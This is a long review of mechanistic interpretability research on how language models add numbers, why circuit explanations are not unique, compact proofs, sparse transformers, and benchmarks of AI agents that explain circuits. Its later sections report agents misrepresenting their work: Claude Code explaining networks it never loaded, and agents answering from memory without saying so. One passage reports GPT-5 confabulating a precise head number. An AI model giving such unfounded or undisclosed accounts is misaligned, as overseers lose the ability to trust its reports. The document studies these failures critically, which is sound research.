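Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use a version of the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

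Here C is a matrix that converts these nine values into the model's activity. With one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a prompt and patched in activity for the original number. The real activity raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Activity rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. They then described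 the inputs of the most important neurons with similar curves, which retained about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't determine how the MLPs combine two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate that step. This is a serious gap for a sentence such as "It adds numbers by rotating a helix", because the evidence is good for the helix but much weaker for the rotation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods working together.

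### How far the accounts conflict

| One-sentence account | Model and inputs | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| It adds angles (clock) | One-layer transformer, all pairs from 0 to 112 | 95% of the variance in the logits |
| It finds a midpoint (pizza) | One-layer transformer with fixed attention, all pairs from 0 to 58 | 99% of the variance, for one circle at a time |
| It combines a rough total with a last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one traced sum | No overall figure |
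| It combines many rules of thumb | Llama3-8B, numbers and results up to 1,000 | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96 |
| It rotates a helix | GPT-J, numbers from 0 to 99 | About 75% of performance, using fitted neurons |

The shares measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which account is best. Differences between models don't explain all the disagreement either. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and concluded that the models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied both models and concluded that they use the clock algorithm.

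Much of this conflict is about the level of description. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this, since that circle would supply the last digit, and the number's size and the largest circle would supply the rough total. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split between computing the answer's approximate size and computing properties such as whether it is even.

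That paper attributes the even-or-odd part mainly to attention layers, while in GPT-J the attention heads mostly move numbers around and the MLPs do the adding. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out one procedure together or just happen to support the same answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the clock algorithm both to GPT-J, which got 80.5% of their sums right, and to Llama3.1-8B, which got 98%. An overseer told only that GPT-J uses an algorithm could therefore overestimate its accuracy, because they would probably expect a model with an algorithm to be reliable and a model with rules of thumb to have gaps.

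Both studies used only single-token numbers and did their patching on problems the model got right. Models that process numbers one digit at a time need extra steps to combine the digits, so an overseer can learn little about long numbers from either account.

### Many explanations of one small network

Better experiments may not settle disagreements like these by identifying one correct account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence can single out one explanation even in a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

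An invented network shows how the problem arises. It has two neurons, P and Q, and outputs 1 when their total activity is above 1.2.

| Inputs | P | Q | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To describe this in words, a researcher has to decide how much activity counts as "on". With a cutoff of 0.5, P means "at least one input is 1", Q means "at least one input is 0", and the output is 1 when both statements are true. With a cutoff of 0.9, P means "both inputs are 1", Q means "both inputs are 0", and the output is 1 when neither is true. These are different algorithms, but both fit every row of the table.

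Activation patching can distinguish these descriptions. Suppose a researcher gives the network two 0s but copies in P's activity of 0.7 from another run. Q is still at 1, so the total is 1.7 and the output is 1. The "at least one" description correctly predicts 1, but the "both" description predicts 0.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and patching didn't show which algorithm it used. They tested two algorithms, and 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every patching test, including some for each algorithm. They also looked for circuits first and then worked out what the circuits computed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 consistent descriptions each.

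As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Testing on more inputs doesn't completely solve the problem either. In a similar XOR network trained without noise, one circuit matched the full network better on noisy inputs, while another did better on inputs far outside the training range.

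These are toy networks with only four basic inputs, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ. But results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to GPT-2. They found two nearly separate circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, and also ran 20 searches that discouraged overlap. The resulting circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6% and together used 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which appeared in all 20 circuits.

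They also examined the three connections that make up their smallest circuit. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would miss their importance, as with the hidden second path in the toy network.

Part of the variety comes from lenient tests. With one search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to perform the task. When a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the two least similar shared 34%. Stricter tests can rule out many alternatives, but here they still left circuits that differed in most of their connections.

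### When rival accounts are good enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an overseer who wants to know what a model will answer to 36 + 59 doesn't need to choose between the heuristics explanation and the helix explanation.

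The reply works as long as the overseer doesn't modify the model and uses it only on the kinds of input researchers have tested. But then the overseer hardly needs an account of the mechanism. Llama3.1-8B's score of 98% on all 10,000 sums is better evidence of how it will do on a two-digit sum than any sentence about how it adds.

Accounts of the mechanism are most useful when someone wants to change the model or use it on new kinds of input, but competing accounts can lead to different predictions in these cases. The clock and pizza networks gave the same answers until researchers removed some of their circles. The two descriptions of the invented XOR network agreed on all four inputs but led to opposite predictions about a patch. Before relying on one account to approve a change, an overseer would need to know whether the others predict the same result.

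## Small models in which the cost of a shorter explanation can be computed

For some very small models, researchers can calculate how much a shorter explanation leaves out, which they can't do when they explain addition in a sentence. They turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about the model's accuracy, then measure how much weaker the proof becomes as it gets shorter. Other researchers try to avoid the loss by training models with so few connections that a whole circuit can be written out.

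### Turning an explanation into a proof

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and on average they get 99.92% of inputs right. The mechanism can be summarized in one sentence: "It attends most to the largest number and copies it." Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 140 times as much attention as 46.

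The sentence has exceptions, because the models reliably copy only numbers above about 6. This rarely matters, since all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs, but someone who used a model only on small numbers could see many more errors.

Gross and colleagues used the explanation to prove statements of this form:

accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b

A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound b from the model's weights. Its tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats length as a measure of how simple an explanation is, and tightness as a measure of how accurate it is.

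The longest proof needs no explanation of how the model works. It consists of running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counting the right answers, which takes about 140 trillion operations. The shortest proof requires no computation, but it shows only that accuracy is at least 0%.

Someone who understands the model can check many inputs at once. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the attention head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mix of numbers can't give a worse result than the worst of them would alone. To prove that the model gets 50, 20, 7, 31 right, it is enough to check inputs made up of 50, 31 and one of the other two numbers. The 31 stays because the model produces its answer at the last position. A proof built this way takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

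A shorter proof also uses the attention pattern. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof lumps them together and assumes they do as much harm as the worst of them could. Typically, copying the largest number favours the right answer by at least 7 logits, while copying a smaller number could favour a wrong answer by up to 43. A number that is 1 below the largest gets about a third of the attention, which reduces its possible harm to about 13 logits. That is still more than 7, so the proof has to count the input as a mistake, even though the model may get it right. For a number that is 3 below the largest, the possible harm is only about 1 logit.

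| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cheap limits on the errors in attention | 2 million | 28.3% |

An overseer with only the third proof might conclude that a model is 70% accurate and reject it, when it is actually almost perfect. Raising the guarantee to 95% would take about 16 times as many operations.

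The last two proofs require about the same amount of computation because neither has a shortcut for the copying step. Gross and colleagues couldn't find one, apparently because they don't understand how the weights carry out the copying. "Copies" accurately describes what the head does, but it stands in for the part of the mechanism they understand least.

A proof's guarantee depends on more than its length. The third proof relies partly on knowing that some quantities barely change from one input to another. Without that knowledge, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Shorter proofs still generally gave weaker guarantees, which Gross and colleagues argue is to be expected unless a model can be compressed without loss.

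The reduction in computation grows with the size of the task. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^148 operations, far more than any computer could perform. The proof based on simplified inputs takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, on the principle that a more complete explanation should give a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. It concluded that the earlier explanations didn't fully account for the networks' behaviour.

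### Why small errors add up

Circuit tests usually replace the omitted parts with their average activity, but a proof has to hold even if those parts take the most harmful values possible. This is a much harder test, and small omissions can ruin the result.

In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The strongest pattern, which gives more attention to larger numbers, is about 600 times stronger than the next. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. In the model they studied most closely, the remainders together changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 in the same units, so the remainders are too weak to make the model give a smaller number more attention than a larger one.

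But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. If researchers instead calculate a limit on the size of each remainder separately and multiply the limits, they have to allow for an error of about 43. With a cruder measure of size, the error is 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63, which is too large for the proof to guarantee anything. Better methods brought the limit down to 5.7, or to 97 for the version that needs the least computation, which produced the 28.3% in the table.

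The errors mostly cancel out, but nobody has a short argument for why they must, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no such argument exists. "The rest is just noise" may therefore be true of a circuit, but showing that each omitted part is small isn't enough to establish it. That requires a calculation or an experiment on all the omitted parts together.

### Training models with few connections

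In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model instead of the explanation. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. To test a circuit, they replaced all activity outside it with its average.

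In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head looks for the opening mark. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and attends where they match. Here the query is nearly constant and the key is the first signal, so the head attends to the opening mark.
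3. The head copies the second signal to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The full circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, each of which is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. "It finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type" is a good summary, and one diagram can show all the details it leaves out.

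Researchers can measure how much error some simplifications introduce. Treating the query as constant on all kinds of text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. Describing the query as constant therefore omits about 18% of what it contributes. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them, so deleting these components could damage other behaviour that the summary doesn't mention.

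In another circuit, the choice of verb can determine whether a short explanation helps a reader predict the model's failures. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the usual summary, "It counts the open brackets," is misleading. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. "It averages the open brackets" is just as short as the usual summary and would lead a reader to expect both failures.

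### What the simplicity costs

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with the same loss on general text. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given model size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

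The simplicity also seems to depend on how the model is trained. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing weights from already-trained image models made their circuits slightly larger on average.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three small circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217.

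### A readable circuit can still be wrong

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits that looked interpretable. But four tests suggested that searching for a small circuit can produce one that works differently from the model.

The researcher made up a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

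In the second test, the researcher compared attention patterns in the full model and the pruned circuit. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, but the circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining nodes respond strongly only to names. Even an accurate description of the pruned circuit would therefore misdescribe the full model.

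Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

The last test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first person's gender. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model averaged 81%. An overseer who relied on such a circuit would expect the model to fail on sentences it usually gets right.

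The nonsense task is probably the weakest of these tests. With enough parts to choose from, a search will find some combination that does almost anything, but this doesn't mean that every circuit for a real task is an accident. The researcher also set the activity outside the circuit to zero instead of its average, and acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the search method, but they leave open whether sparse training is useful.

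The bracket circuit is better supported because its predictions came true in the full model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. A circuit passes only if the result stays the same when researchers swap any values the explanation treats as equivalent and give supposedly irrelevant parts any value they normally take.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes another strict standard as a set of axioms. Each step of an explanation must closely match the corresponding step in the model. Each sequence of steps from the beginning must also match closely, because small errors can compound. Replacing the model's early steps with the explanation's version must leave the output nearly unchanged. An explanation would fail if it had a node responding to female names where the model's node responds to male names, even if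 the final answers agreed. The paper presents its axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time from the full model, and a language model wrote a one-line description of the text where removing it made a difference, along with a short program to detect such text. They then put the weight back only where the description applied. A description passed if it covered no more than half of the text, if putting the weight back there restored at least 75% of its effect, and if putting it back everywhere else restored no more than 25%.

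On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model reliably passed, as did 9.6% from a sparse model trained on stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% from two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make models easier to describe, and this result doesn't depend on the disputed search. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable one-line description.

### What carries over to larger models

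Proofs have not scaled well so far. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a model with an MLP layer, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) showed how to build a proof from automatically extracted features, so that researchers wouldn't need to write a new proof for each model. In a language model with 33 million parameters, however, the error terms were too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the whole model.

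Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, they retained 10% of the performance recovered with all the features. Training the features to interact less raised this to about 60%. A summary that describes features one at a time leaves out these interactions, even if each label is accurate.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on how far the networks used to extract features can deviate from single layers of GPT-2. The bounds grew in later layers, until they doubted that the features still allowed a meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds don't fully explain this growth, because adversarial attacks also found larger errors in those layers. Their tools can't yet extend the bounds to the whole model.

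Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The method might let researchers study one important behaviour of a large model, but both experiments used four-layer models.

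Sparsity doesn't determine which circuit to report, either. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared dense and sparse models with about 416 million parameters. How they broke ties between attention heads with equal scores strongly affected whether the two models appeared to use the same heads.

Long lists also caused the bracket failure in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced. An overseer could therefore use a sparse model's circuit to decide what to test in a dense model, and the test would be useful even if the dense model worked differently.

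## AI agents that explain circuits whose function is already known

Sparse training makes circuits easier to read, but it doesn't give researchers a known correct explanation to check theirs against. They can get one by writing a program first and then building a network that carries it out. In 2026, researchers used networks like this to test how well AI agents explain circuits. The agents were often right about what a circuit does but wrong about how its parts do it.

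### Building a network from a program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that converts short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The tiny compiled transformer that computes the share of x's so far comes from a program with three lines:

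1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The first line becomes an MLP layer, and the other two become one attention head. Given "x a c x", the MLP layer outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, and the head turns these values into 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on them as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

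In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic by training new networks to follow the same programs. During training, they applied matching activation patches to the new network and the compiled one, and penalized the new network if the two outputs differed. They also patched parts of the new network that have no role in the program, and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, these parts influenced the answers. The finished networks' weights look much like those of ordinary trained networks.

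The answer key is limited because training forces each head or MLP layer to match the program as a whole but doesn't check what happens inside. The results also depend on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activity with its average, only parts inside the intended circuit affected the output, but when they replaced it with zeros, parts outside the circuit did too. They accept that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

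An early attempt to recover the programs showed that a recovered program can behave like the original without matching it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read a compiled network's weights and write out the original program. It reproduced just over 30% of programs exactly, and just over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, so in roughly 40% of cases it wrote a different program that did the same job. Some differences may be trivial, but others could mislead someone trying to modify the network.

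### A benchmark for explanations

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these networks into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. Most of the circuits have only one or two parts, and together they have 163. For each part, they used the program to write a reference description and assign one of five roles, such as "indicator" for a part that detects a property of a token. They left out the GPT-2 name circuit because a language model might remember the published explanation.

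An agent receives the list of parts and five examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which takes each part through a loop:

1. Observe: it writes and runs code to examine the part's activity or attention.
2. Hypothesize: it proposes what the part does.
3. Validate: it designs an intervention, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

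If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. It then assigns the roles and describes each part in one sentence and the task of the whole circuit in one or two. The language models available through commercial services cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit.

If HYVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. But in the prompt for the final summary, Khan and colleagues state that all the parts have been validated. A failed or unfinished test can therefore disappear before the agent writes the sentence an overseer would read.

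Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each description, and the lower score counted. Descriptions of parts got 0 if wrong, 0.5 if partly correct and 1 if correct. Descriptions of whole circuits were marked either right or wrong. To check the scoring, two people independently rated 68 descriptions of parts and 40 of whole circuits without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.83 for parts and 0.96 for circuits. Agreement between the people and the language models was 0.76 for parts and 0.80 for circuits, so the automatic scores seem fairly reliable.

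### Right about the circuit, wrong about its parts

| Model running HYVE | Roles correct | Score for describing parts | Whole circuits described correctly | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Gemini described 83% of the circuits correctly but scored only 0.59 for its descriptions of their parts. Partly correct descriptions earn half a point, so between 18% and 59% of the 163 part descriptions were fully correct, and at least 67 contained an error or omission. Gemini got only 14 circuits wrong, and 14 circuits of average size have about 27 parts. Many of the errors and omissions must therefore be in circuits that Gemini summarized correctly, unless the faulty descriptions were concentrated in the largest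 circuits.

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, most attention heads are "aggregators" and the rest are "routers", while most MLP layers are "mappers". Someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would be right 64% of the time, close to Qwen's 67%, without running an experiment.

Finding the parts of a circuit seems to be easier than explaining them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* lists published median scores of 0.91 and 0.96 for two existing methods of locating circuits, on 16 of the InterpBench networks. These scores measure how well a method ranks real connections above irrelevant ones, so they aren't directly comparable with HYVE's. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that an explanation is accurate just because the researchers found the right parts.

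### A half-correct account of the running fraction

An explanation can summarize a circuit correctly and still get its mechanism wrong, as happened with the circuit for the share of x's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP layer's output for an x differed from its output for other tokens by about 2.65, while the outputs for other tokens differed from each other by at most 0.07. It hypothesized that the layer detects x's. It then replaced the output for an x with the output for another token, which had 97% of the expected effect, and did the reverse, which had 99%. It described this part correctly, and it correctly summarized the circuit as computing the proportion of x's so far.

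The attention head was harder to describe. One agent wrote that the head collects the marks from earlier positions but "attends preferentially to 'x' positions". Khan and colleagues rated this partly correct, because the head does collect the marks but should attend equally to every position. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the head gave each x twice as much attention as any other token:

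| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with equal attention | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output with double attention to x's | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With double attention, every answer after the first would be too high, so the agent's description conflicts with the network's correct answers unless another part corrects the error. The equal attention in the reference description comes from the program. Training doesn't force the head to match it exactly, but a strong preference for x's would be hard to reconcile with the output.

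The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would happen whether the head attends equally or prefers x's, so the test could show that the head is needed but could not reveal the mistake. A better test would force the head to attend equally. If it normally does so, the output should stay the same.

An engineer who wanted the network to track c's instead of x's would only need to change what the MLP layer marks. Someone who believed the head looks for x's would think the head had to change too. The summary "It computes the proportion of x's so far" is correct but doesn't help the engineer decide which parts to change.

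The agent can also write a correct summary without understanding the mechanism, because it has examples of the task. If "c x a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, it is easy to guess that the output is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The agent is prompted to base its summary on both the examples and the mechanisms, and to favor the examples if they conflict. This is sensible for describing the task, but a correct summary can then hide a faulty account of the parts.

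The experiments still help. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, Gemini's share of correct summaries fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's fell from 75% to 65%. But both models summarized most of the circuits correctly without any causal test.

### Explanations without causal tests

Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It used the same language model as one version of HYVE and had the same information, but it didn't have to follow the loop. The researchers then checked what it had done:

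| Evidence behind the explanation | Circuits |
|---|---|
| At least one causal intervention | 15 |
| Observations only | 12 |
| Input and output examples only, without loading the network | 4 |

Claude Code and HYVE each described the whole circuit correctly in 76.7% of cases, although Claude Code's descriptions of the parts were worse. A reader therefore can't tell from a summary's accuracy whether the agent experimented on the network. In four cases, an overseer would have received an explanation of a network that the agent had never opened.

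Requiring a causal test doesn't ensure that the agent carries out a good one. On a sample of 17 parts, two people rated how well each model's planned experiments tested its hypotheses, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's plans were rated highest, averaging 1.71, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its plans averaged 1.24. The plan ratings are less certain than the code results because agreement between the two raters was low (a kappa of 0.37). Even specialists may disagree about whether an experiment supports a sentence, and an overseer who sees only the sentence can't judge whether it does.

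### Three-number addition in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues then tested HYVE on a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B, which adds three numbers in prompts such as "A+B+C=". Other researchers had found the circuit, but they hadn't described the role of each part. Khan and colleagues worked out reference descriptions for ten parts by intervening on 99 sums that the model normally gets right. Some of the results were:

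| What the researchers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Head 16.21, which carries the first number | 19% |
| Head 15.13, which carries the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3, which carries the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31, a backup for the third number | 98% |
| Heads 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| Heads 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1, a second backup | 12% |
| The MLP in the last layer | 99% |

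Three people rated the agents' descriptions of the ten parts, and the majority verdict counted:

| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1 shows the value of testing and revising hypotheses in a loop. Claude first hypothesized that this head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing it didn't reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, removed it together with the other two heads, and saw a further drop in accuracy.

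Gemini scored highest on the benchmark for describing parts and whole circuits, but it did much worse here. It often treated a part as a cause because the part's output favoured the right answer. This inference can fail, as it does for the MLP in the last layer. When the researchers converted that MLP's output directly into scores for possible answers, the right answer was among the top five 57% of the time. Removing the layer lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but an agent that relied on the scores could easily write "This layer produces the answer".

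Four parts like this one, which have little or no effect when removed alone, were deliberately included in the list. The standard HYVE prompt describes all the listed parts as causally relevant. If Khan and colleagues used that prompt unchanged for this circuit, it would have made the error more likely, though Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided it. One circuit with ten parts is too small a sample to rank the models, but given Gemini's results, an overseer has good reason not to rely on an agent's benchmark score when the agent explains a real model.

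### When the answer key is a published paper

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues took their reference answers from earlier research instead of programs. They built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six published circuits. Two of the circuits predict the name that completes a sentence. The other four compare years, form acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and track which object is in which box. GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

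The agent seemed to do fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments. The agent averaged about 14 experimental requests per part. A score based only on agreement with the published descriptions did not count whether the agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts.

Some of the published descriptions were also questionable. Earlier researchers had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent didn't consistently find this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit the sentences about names that the earlier researchers studied, but an overseer who took it as a general description would usually be wrong.

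A similar problem affected the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. Its original description includes 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention at least half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. An agent that described such a head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the original description.

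An agent may also explain a known circuit partly from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the GPT-2 name circuit, it listed the types of heads and many of the head numbers without running an experiment. During the analysis, it didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. An overseer would have had little chance of noticing that Claude might be relying on memory.

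GPT-5 made errors when it described the circuit from memory. It listed head 7.6 among the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but the published list doesn't include that head. The precise number makes this confabulation look like a measurement.

To find out how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions:

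noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If the agent had ignored the results, its accuracy would have stayed the same even at α = 1. Accuracy on the name circuit fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent wasn't working from memory alone. But accuracy changed little at lower values of α, even when the shuffled values had more weight than the real ones. The agent may have found the real pattern by comparing many noisy results, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

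An agent can make a good guess at a circuit's mechanism without recognising the paper that describes it. Claude said that it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but its general account of how such a circuit might work was close to the published one. Using circuits compiled from varied programs reduces the risk of memorisation, but an agent can still guess the mechanism from the task.

### Swapping heads to test whether they do the same job

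Agents and researchers often put several attention heads in one group and give the group a single description. Haklay and colleagues propose testing this grouping by swapping the weights of two heads in the group, which doesn't require a known correct explanation. If the two heads do the same job, the swap should barely change the model's output.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends, called KQ, and another that determines what it writes, called OV. The researchers swap each set separately and compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same:

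distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

For example, if swapping KQ gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping OV gives 0.09, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.25. The researchers calculated the distances on 40 prompts per task, then scored each grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette score. For a single head, it is:

silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

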